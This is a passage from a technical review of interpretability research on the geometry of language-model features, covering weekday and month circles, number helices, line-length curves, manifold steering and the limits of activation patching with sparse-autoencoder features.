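Here the four vectors form a parallelogram, and the shared difference represents royalty. If the two differences are parallel but have different lengths, the vectors form a trapezoid. The cosine between the differences is 1 in both cases.

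Li and colleagues looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-2B's dictionaries by computing the differences between all pairs of decoder vectors and grouping similar ones, but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the network's activations in an early layer for pairs of words with known relations, such as country and capital. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too.

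The distortion came partly from properties unrelated to meaning. The differences varied most along a direction that mainly tracked word length. As a made-up example, let the first coordinate be 0 for a country and 1 for a capital, and let the second be the number of letters. Japan is then (0, 5), Tokyo (1, 5), Switzerland (0, 11) and Bern (1, 4). The differences from country to capital are (1, 0) and (1, −7), and their cosine is 0.14. Without the second coordinate, both differences are 1, so they match exactly.

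Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which known groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. The parallelograms and trapezoids were then much clearer.

This is weaker evidence than the co-activation result. The method uses the relation labels to choose its directions, so it would tighten the groups to some extent even if the labels were arbitrary. Li and colleagues report no test with shuffled labels for this step. The improved shapes are also made of word activations, so they don't show that SAE features form parallelograms. And a difference captures a relation only if the relation amounts to adding the same vector each time. If countries and capitals were related by a rotation, for example, the differences could point in many directions.

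### Comparing whole tables of distances

None of the measures so far can compare the features of two networks directly, because the networks have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brains and computer models. In 2008, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis, which compares distances instead of vectors:

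1. Present the same items, such as a set of pictures, to both systems.
2. Within each system, compute a distance between the responses to every pair of items, often 1 minus their correlation.
3. Correlate the two tables of distances, usually by rank, using each pair once.

A table of distances can also come from a hypothesis. For the weekdays, one can compare 1 minus the cosine with the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the week. If the days lie in order around the circle, the rank correlation is 1. If each day is instead two places after the previous one, the correlation is −0.5, so this comparison distinguishes the two arrangements, which the average cosine did not.

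The 21 distances come from only seven vectors, so they are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of the result. Shuffling the names of the days is safer. Of the 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven positions, only 14 put the days in order around the circle, in either direction, so a perfect score has a 1 in 360 chance of occurring at random.

The method requires the researcher to know which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. This is easy for pictures but hard for features, because the numbering of features in one dictionary is unrelated to the numbering in another. The researcher has to match the features first, and a poor match can hide a real similarity. After matching features, researchers have found high similarity between the middle layers of different language models, including for groups of features with related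 meanings. But matching by behaviour favours features that are already alike, so these scores should be compared with scores from randomly matched features.

Broad categories can also dominate a single correlation between tables. Two systems that both separate animals from tools will correlate highly even if they arrange the animals differently.

### Which inner product?

Every angle so far rests on the ordinary dot product, but there are others. Any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines an inner product:

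⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

Under the ordinary inner product, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal. Under the inner product xᵀMy, where M has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine is 0.5. Both inner products are mathematically valid, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training does not supply a measure of distance or angle between features. A language model scores each possible next word by the dot product λ · γ, where λ is a vector for the context and γ is the word's unembedding vector. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between the γ vectors. Because the training loss depends only on the predictions, it is the same for all these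 sets of angles.

Park and colleagues use the meanings of concepts to justify a choice of inner product. They describe a concept as a contrast that can change in isolation, such as male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the change from English to French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" are all words. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change to both languages at once. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal.

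This choice affects interventions. Suppose the unembedding direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language is (−1, 2). Under the matrix M above they are orthogonal, because M(1, 0) = (1, 0.5), whose dot product with (−1, 2) is 0. Park and colleagues prove that this transformed vector is the right one to add to the context vector λ. Adding (1, 0.5) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. A researcher using the ordinary dot product would add (1, 0) itself, which also raises the gender score by 1 but lowers the language score by 1.

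Finding M from a long list of separable concepts would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept reveals little about another that is separable from it. This leads to a product that needs only the unembedding vectors, which *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes as

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors γ. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure called whitening. It multiplies each γ by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions, and then uses the ordinary dot product.

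*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. The essay applies the code from a later paper by Park and colleagues, on hierarchies of concepts, to cases that should show no structure. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness. Categories filled with random words showed the same pattern as real ones such as mammals and birds, and so did unembedding vectors taken before any training. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented scheme of categories would pass the test.

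The result for untrained vectors is the most damaging because it means that near-orthogonality after whitening is not evidence that a model has learned the concepts. The case of joy and sadness is less clear because, in Park and colleagues' original account, the concept would be the contrast from sadness to joy. That contrast has a single direction that can be reversed, so the vectors for the two categories need not be opposites. The objection also doesn't refute the result about interventions, though that result holds only if the chosen M makes separable concepts orthogonal.

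*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that versions of the idea that concepts are directions differ in which representations they treat as the same. Cosines are meaningful if representations are treated as the same only when they differ by a rotation, but arbitrary if they can differ by any invertible matrix. Some other relations are preserved even under any invertible matrix. An exact parallelogram remains a parallelogram, the product of an encoder vector with a decoder vector stays the same when both change to match, and co-activation counts don't change.

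The causal inner product applies to the vectors at the model's output, but most SAE features lie in earlier layers. In those layers there is some reason to use the ordinary inner product, because each layer norm divides by essentially the ordinary length of the residual stream's vector, and stretching the stream's axes would change that length and therefore the computation. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that even at the output, the ordinary inner product partly captures meaning, although the training objective doesn't single it out.

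Another option for earlier layers is to compare directions by what they do to the output. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ E[JᵀJ] v

where J is the matrix of gradients of all the logits with respect to the residual stream at one layer. The product is large if small steps along u and v change the logits in similar ways, even if u and v are orthogonal in the ordinary sense. Sarkar and Deka attribute this form to Park and colleagues, whose own product uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors instead.

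This product is closer to what patching measures, but like attribution patching, it is reliable only for small changes. Calculating it exactly for Gemma-2-2B also takes about 2,300 backward passes per input, so Sarkar and Deka used an indirect method to estimate how many dimensions at layer 12 affect the output. Their estimate was about 1,990 of 2,304, but it is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 545 to 5,130.

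## What arrangements of features have been found, and do networks compute with them?

Compression alone can arrange the months in a circle, so finding this shape does not show that the network uses it. Evidence of use has to come from interventions or from the weights that act on the shape, and even a successful intervention can be ambiguous. If moving an activation from the "Monday" point to the "Thursday" point changes the model's answer, later layers must distinguish the two points, but they might do this equally well if the seven days were in a random order.

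### Features that need more than one direction

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that no single direction can represent. They define a feature as a function that gives a vector for every input on which it is active. If the vector has several coordinates, the feature might still be several simpler features side by side. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

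- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, and at least one case needs fewer dimensions than the whole. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0, and if the horizontal coordinate is 0, the vertical one must be 1 or −1. The coordinates therefore depend on each other, and rotating the circle does not change this. No large part of the circle lies on a straight line, either.

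Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around one line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Both scores describe the distribution of activations, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that neither involves an intervention.

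To find candidates, they grouped SAE features by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. They then reconstructed activations using only the features in one group and plotted the result along its main directions. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 features into 1,000 groups. One group showed the weekdays in order around a circle, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. The weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. In that model, "winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday.

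### How common are such shapes?

Most groups showed nothing so clear. The researchers inspected about 500 groups from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B, and in Mistral they found no other obviously interesting and irreducible features. The circles also did not rank at the top by score. In one ranking of GPT-2's 1,000 groups that combined the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th.

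Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise other shapes, most shapes may need more than two dimensions, the grouping may be too weak, or there may be few to find.

Some critics suspect that researchers find circles because they look for them. Earlier work had shown that small networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) represent numbers on circles, so researchers already expected to see them. Two-dimensional plots also make flat shapes easier to find, and a complicated four-dimensional shape could look like a circle in one plot and like noise in another. Others reply that a circle is the natural way to represent a quantity that wraps around, so circles should be common whether or not anyone looks for them. Even if that is right about the individual findings, a few examples such as weekdays and months are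 poor evidence that most features belong to some larger shape.

### Moving a point around the weekday circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They used every combination of starting point and interval, up to seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
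|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 cannot do this arithmetic. It has the circles, but they are of no use, at least for these tasks.

In the other two models, the researchers intervened at the token that names the day or month:

1. They reduced the activations to their five main directions and fitted a linear map from these to a circle, with each day or month at its proper angle.
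2. They moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day or month, calculated from the angle alone and not copied from another run.
3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day or month remained.

They compared this with replacing the whole activation, replacing only its five main directions, and setting all of it to the average. They measured the difference between the logits of the original and new answers, over 294 replacements for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, moving the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. So two numbers carry nearly all the information about the day that later layers use for the task.

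Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching the five main directions, but the comparison is uneven. The circle patch erased the rest of the activation, while the five-direction patch left it unchanged, so the original day could still influence the answer through it.

The circle from the SAE features also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it moved the average logit difference to −2.01, where a negative value favours the new answer. A circle fitted directly to the task's activations moved it to −2.58. The SAE circle transferred better, however. When the researchers used both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03, which is almost no preference. The features evidently capture something that persists across layers.

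All these tests move an activation between seven or twelve known points, so they would work even if the points were out of order. Engels and colleagues also tried a grid of positions in the plane, inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, so the model assigns a sector of the plane to each day. They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" lie slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time, but they did not test whether the model uses the positions in between. None of the experiments shows that the model adds two days to Monday by rotating the activation two sevenths of the way around the circle.

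### Numbers on a helix

The idea that a model might calculate by rotation has more support in ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. They focused on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers that gets 80.5% of the sums right.

They found that the activation for a number a has a part that grows steadily with a, and parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They describe it as a matrix C times a short list of functions:

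activation(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

With a single period T, the formula traces a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. With four periods, it uses nine functions. The circle with T = 10 gives the number's last digit, and the circle with T = 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

Adding numbers on such circles means adding their angles. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 12. The other circles and the straight part supply the rest of the answer. Researchers call this the clock algorithm.

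To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the activation at a number's token with the value from the helix formula instead of the real activation from the other prompt. They measured the largest increase in the right answer's logit at any layer, which the table gives as a percentage of the increase from patching in the real activation. They compared the helix with the activation's nine main directions, the formula without its linear term, and a polynomial with nine terms.

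| Task | Helix | Circles only | Main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, and more than the main directions do. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the fit depends on their order. For division, multiplication and the equation, the main directions do better, and the model probably uses further structure that the helix doesn't capture.

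The researchers then combined activation patching with path patching to find which components work on the helix. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 have large total effects but small direct effects on the logits, and a helix for the sum describes their outputs increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, the MLP layers have larger direct effects. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the earlier MLP layers build the helix for a + b and the later ones turn it into an answer.

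The central step of the clock algorithm is adding angles, which requires products, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The researchers could not isolate where or how the MLP layers compute these products, and other algorithms can also add on circles. The evidence is therefore strong that GPT-J represents both inputs and answers on a helix, but weaker that it uses the clock algorithm to compute the answers.

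### Calendar sums without the calendar circle

A model that can add ordinary numbers can add days without using a circular representation of the week. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February.

They used distributed alignment search, the method that looks for directions by their effect on the output, to locate the starting month, the interval and the answer at the last token. Just before the MLP at layer 18, replacing the starting month or the interval succeeded over 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could replace the answer instead. The same happened with weekdays, hours of the day and plain addition, which suggested that one mechanism handles all four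 tasks.

Patching between tasks supports this. Patching the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". In the other direction, patching "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Such patches gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those that were too high by 100, and never produced a month. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but patching from them gave different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

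The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but in 63% of these patches the sum of 30 or its equivalent was already present. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the number into a month.

Makelov and colleagues showed that distributed alignment search can find directions that the network does not normally use. That is less of a worry here, because Feucht and colleagues trained the directions separately for each task, and nothing in that training linked 14 to February. They also fitted circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 to plain addition, and found that moving activations around these circles shifted the answers to calendar questions as predicted. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activation probably carry the sum as well. In the layer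 18 MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total there, do much of the adding, with separate groups for different periods.

This model has the calendar circle at the token that names the day or month, but at the last token the researchers could not reliably find it until layers 22–25, well after the addition. They searched only the five main directions, so they could have missed a faint circle. Engels and colleagues found a circle for the answer from about layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, after subtracting everything that each of the two inputs explained on its own. The patches between tasks are therefore better evidence than the failure to find the circle earlier.

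The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues showed that later layers use the position on the circle to identify the day in the question. Feucht and colleagues showed that, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, those layers convert the day to a number before adding. The model stores the input on the circle but computes the sum with a different arrangement, which patching the circle alone would not have revealed.

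### Comparing two curves to find the end of a line

In another case, the computation seems to depend on the shape itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word will fit. In the paper's main example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is about 50. The model starts a new line if the next word is "aluminum" but not if it is "tin".

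The character count lies along a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe (a weighted sum fitted to the activations) predicts it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. The researchers found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions contain 95% of its variance. Ten dictionary features together reproduce the whole curve closely. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 characters, and for most counts, two of them are active at once.

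The length of the earlier lines forms a similar curve. Certain attention heads compare the two, and a simplified version shows why a curve helps. Put a count of i characters at an angle of i degrees on a circle, and a line width of k characters at k degrees. If the head's query map turns the counts forward by 10°, the dot product of query and key is

cos(k − i − 10°)

This is highest when k − i = 10, so the head attends most strongly to the end of an earlier line when ten characters remain, whatever the line width. If the counts lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak at a particular difference.

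The peak in this example is very broad, since cos 10° is still 0.98. Additional dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After the head applies its query and key maps, the cosine rises to almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. Another head, chosen at random from the same layer, shows almost no such pattern.

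A single head cannot measure the remaining space accurately. One head, for example, responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads turn the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal directions, so a flat boundary can separate activations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary calculated from averages separated line ends from other tokens fairly well (AUC 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

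Gurnee and colleagues tested the account in several ways:

- Removing the six-dimensional space raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing random spaces of the same size served as the control.
- Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions was enough.
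- Inserting the characters "@@", which often mark a position in records of code changes, drew the attention of the counting heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Among 180 two-character strings, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly came from code or resembled delimiters.

The replacement test has the same limitation as the one on the weekday circle, because it could work with any arrangement of the counts. The heads' weights are stronger evidence. In six dimensions, no single linear map could pair 150 randomly placed counts with 150 randomly placed widths at a constant offset. The heads' maps can do it because both sets of points lie in order on curves of matching shape.

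Parts of the mechanism are still unclear, such as how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines and handles a next word made of several tokens. The method also relied on a known quantity that is easy to vary. The team first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They found the curves only after learning from dictionary features what to look for.

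### What does distance along a curve mean?

The straight-line distance between two points on a curve can be misleading, because the points may be much farther apart along the curve. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, work out when the distance along the curve should match a distance between concepts.

They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days between each pair. They then make two assumptions. Each value corresponds to exactly one vector of length one, and the vectors change continuously with the values. For values close to each other, the cosine between their vectors depends only on the distance d between them, and falls as the distance grows:

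cosine = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

The main result follows in a few lines. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. When d is small, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Adding up many small steps gives

length of path along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of path between the values

For example, if g′(0) is −0.02, the factor is 0.2, and two values ten units apart are separated by a length of 2 along the curve. The assumption covers only close neighbours, so it doesn't constrain the cosines between distant points, which can rise and fall as Gurnee and colleagues observed.

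The theory also suggests why a curve might bend through more dimensions than necessary. If a value z has the coordinates (1, z, z²), a later layer can use the weights (0.25, −1, 1) to compute (z − 0.5)², which is smallest in the middle of the range from 0 to 1. No weighted sum could do this with z alone. Bending through more dimensions lets later linear maps compute more functions of z.

Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on colours and dates in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns whole texts into vectors, and on the years 1900–1999 in GPT-2 small. For dates, the length along the curve between two dates had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them. The result for colours was weaker. The years lay in almost perfect order along the curve, but the curve was stretched towards the end of the century, so its length was not proportional to the number of years.

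The researchers then tried another distance, based on the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (GPT-2 came out in 2019), and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. A model may plausibly separate recent years more finely, but they chose this scale after the simpler one had failed. When values lie in order along a single curve, some distance will always fit, so the theory makes a real prediction only if the distance is fixed in advance. For the colours and dates, they also had to keep only the first few main directions, although the discarded ones often had clear structure too. They didn't intervene on the model, so they tested only whether these shapes exist, not whether the model uses them.

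### Following the curve or cutting across it

If the shape of a curve matters for the output, moving an activation along the curve should have a different effect from moving it in a straight line between the same two points. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared these two movements in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for each answer at layer 28, and another to the model's output probabilities. The output probabilities also form a loop for weekdays, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

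Distances along the first curve matched distances along the second much better than straight-line distances did:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then replaced the activation with 50 points on the way from one answer to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any of the expected answers in some tasks. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), an earlier study of how language models represent probability distributions, similarly found that steering along a fitted curve kept the model's predictions much closer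 to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line.

Part of this result follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is bound to give those answers along the way. Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is more informative. They specified a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the bends of the original curve, even though the search targeted outputs.

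Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, ten layers after the MLP at layer 18 has added the numbers. The circle there represents an answer that the model has already computed. Its shape affects which other answers receive some probability, but that isn't evidence that the model did the arithmetic on the circle.

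## How can patching handle several features that form one structure?

Marks and colleagues measure an edge by changing one upstream feature and holding the others at their original values. When several features together place an activation on a circle, changing one of them can move the activation off the circle, to a point the network never produces on real text. The measured effect may then reflect how later layers handle a strange input.

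### Patching half of a circle

Suppose the days of the week lie in order around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is 51.4° further round, so Wednesday is at (−0.223, 0.975). Suppose also that one feature writes the first coordinate and another writes the second. (SAE strengths can't be negative, so in a real dictionary the circle's centre would have to be away from the origin, but distances from the centre would be the same.) The table shows the result of patching values from a Wednesday prompt into a Monday prompt, and what lies halfway between the two days.

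| Change | Result | Length | Closest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | Monday |
| First coordinate only | (−0.223, 0) | 0.22 | Thursday and Friday equally |
| Second coordinate only | (1, 0.975) | 1.40 | Tuesday |
| Both coordinates | (−0.223, 0.975) | 1 | Wednesday |
| Halfway, in a straight line | (0.389, 0.487) | 0.62 | Tuesday |
| Halfway, along the circle | (0.623, 0.782) | 1 | Tuesday |

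Patching only the first coordinate gives a short vector that points between Thursday and Friday, although the experiment involves neither day. The straight-line midpoint has Tuesday's direction but only 62% of its length. For days three places apart, the midpoint's length falls to 22%.

If a dictionary has one feature per day, a patch that switches "Wednesday" on without switching "Monday" off leaves the sum of their vectors at (0.777, 0.975), which is too long and points towards Tuesday.

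Single patches can also miss a connection altogether. Suppose a later feature detects Wednesday by taking the dot product with Wednesday's direction, subtracting 0.9 and applying a ReLU. The dot product starts at −0.22. It rises to 0.05 after patching only the first coordinate and to 0.73 after patching only the second. The detector stays off in all three cases, so both single edges have zero weight. Patching both coordinates together raises the dot product to 1 and the detector's output to 0.1. This is one of the hidden interactions described earlier.

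Setting features to zero is no safer, because with both coordinates at zero, the activation is at the centre of the circle, equally far from all seven days. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that simple ablations can move activations away from where the data lie.

### Three ways to cover a curve

The remedy seems to be to patch all the features of a shape together, but someone first has to find them. How hard that is depends on how the dictionary divides the shape. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold (a curved set such as a circle). They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one manifold:

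- In shattering, each feature covers a small piece, and different pieces have almost entirely different active features. One feature per weekday would be an example.
- In compact capture, a small fixed group of features writes every point. The group has no more features than the manifold has dimensions to bend through, so a circle needs two.
- In dilution, many partly redundant features cover overlapping regions, and no such small group is enough.

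The first test used synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes and Möbius strips. Each data point was a sum of points from a few of these manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. Compact capture worked best when the SAE kept about four features active per input. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, the SAE spread each manifold over redundant features.

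Real SAEs were diluted. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active features per token, and analysed those that explained over 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving even after they had added many more features than the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Choosing features one at a time does not always find the smallest group, so this method may somewhat exaggerate the dilution.

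The individual features in such a structure often make sense on their own. Goodfire's essay *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature curve with a "cold weather" feature at one end and an "extreme heat" feature at the other. Many SAEs represent years with some features for the last digit, each active every ten years, and others for the decade. Patching only the last-digit features from a prompt about 1992 into one about 1987 would therefore change the represented year to 1982.

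Dilution also makes it easy to miss part of the shape. Suppose the chosen group of features contributes 80% of the weekday circle, and the rest is in other features or the error term. Patching Wednesday into Monday then gives 0.8 × Wednesday + 0.2 × Monday, or (0.022, 0.780). This vector is still closest to Wednesday, but it is too short and is rotated partway towards Tuesday.

### Finding the group

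Bhalla and colleagues look for groups through a model borrowed from physics, the Ising model. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j depend on each other once the model has accounted for all the others. If there are only two features, both h values are zero and J is 0.5, the features are in the same state 2.7 times as often as in opposite states. If two features are correlated only because each is correlated with a third, their coupling is zero.

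Under compact capture, the features of one manifold are active together and have positive couplings. Under shattering, they are mutually exclusive, so their couplings are negative. Diluted manifolds have both positive and negative couplings. The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

In the synthetic data, these groups matched the true manifolds. For Llama, the researchers compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active when the other is) separated the three concepts best, while decoder cosines and ordinary correlations failed. Nine features are too few to rank the measures in general, and decoder cosines did work for Engels and colleagues, who used them to find circles. On a full dictionary, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours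 and political bias, and a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing.

Bhalla and colleagues themselves call this kind of grouping unreliable, because many features respond to several things and obscure the pattern. Feature labels do not help much either. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists 23 SAE features that together reconstruct a curve of words with endings like "-ore". The features' labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" and boundaries between XML tags, and none is about rhyme.

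Researchers disagree about whether most features need grouping. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn different features from run to run because one manifold can be divided in many equally good ways. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead defend treating features as single directions. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the most common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features also appeared at every larger size they trained, up to about 131,000. Between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, 26–59% of the features matched.

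This is good evidence that many features are more stable than people often assume. It doesn't rule out manifolds, because a stable feature, such as "cold weather", could still cover one piece of a curve. Peng and colleagues' proof that the true features are unique also assumes that every combination of features, up to some number, can occur. Mutually exclusive features, such as the pieces of a shattered curve, break that assumption.

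### What happens off the curve

Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single SAE features is often ineffective because it pushes activations off their manifold, but they did not test this by steering with single features. More direct evidence comes from experiments that deliberately move activations off a curve by following a straight line between two points on it.

Goodfire's clearest example is a small model of a video game in which a car drives up and down a valley. The model predicts the next image from the current one and an action. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled. Some of these lines passed close to another part of the curve, which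 made the car jump to the position represented there.

Wurgaft and colleagues report the same experiment in detail, with 20 steps between two positions. They also found that the probabilities for the car's position were more spread out on the straight path than on the curved one. That adds little, because they calculated those probabilities from the activation's distance to the average activation for each position, so a path that leaves the curve will tend to give more spread-out probabilities. The blurred images are better evidence, since the model's own decoder produced them.

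In their language-model tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs along each path were from those the model normally gives:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also tried a shape with two coordinates. When a prompt is made of a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the model arranges those words as a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's position on the grid in one direction and left its position in the other almost unchanged. A single coordinate can therefore be safe to change if the change follows the sheet. All these experiments replaced the whole activation at one layer, so the results don't show which later components respond to the shape.

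### Regions instead of directions

If groups are hard to recover from single directions, one could train dictionaries with larger units. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions. Each region k has a centre μ_k and ten directions of local variation, which form the columns of a matrix W_k:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

Here z is the position within the region. The method, called a mixture of factor analysers, calculates the probability that an activation belongs to each region. Shafran and colleagues trained versions with 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions cover a broad theme such as film genres, and others cover a single word such as "National" in different contexts.

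They tested the regions on a benchmark where patching should change one property, such as the continent of a city, or which option in a multiple-choice question the model points to. The scores are percentages:

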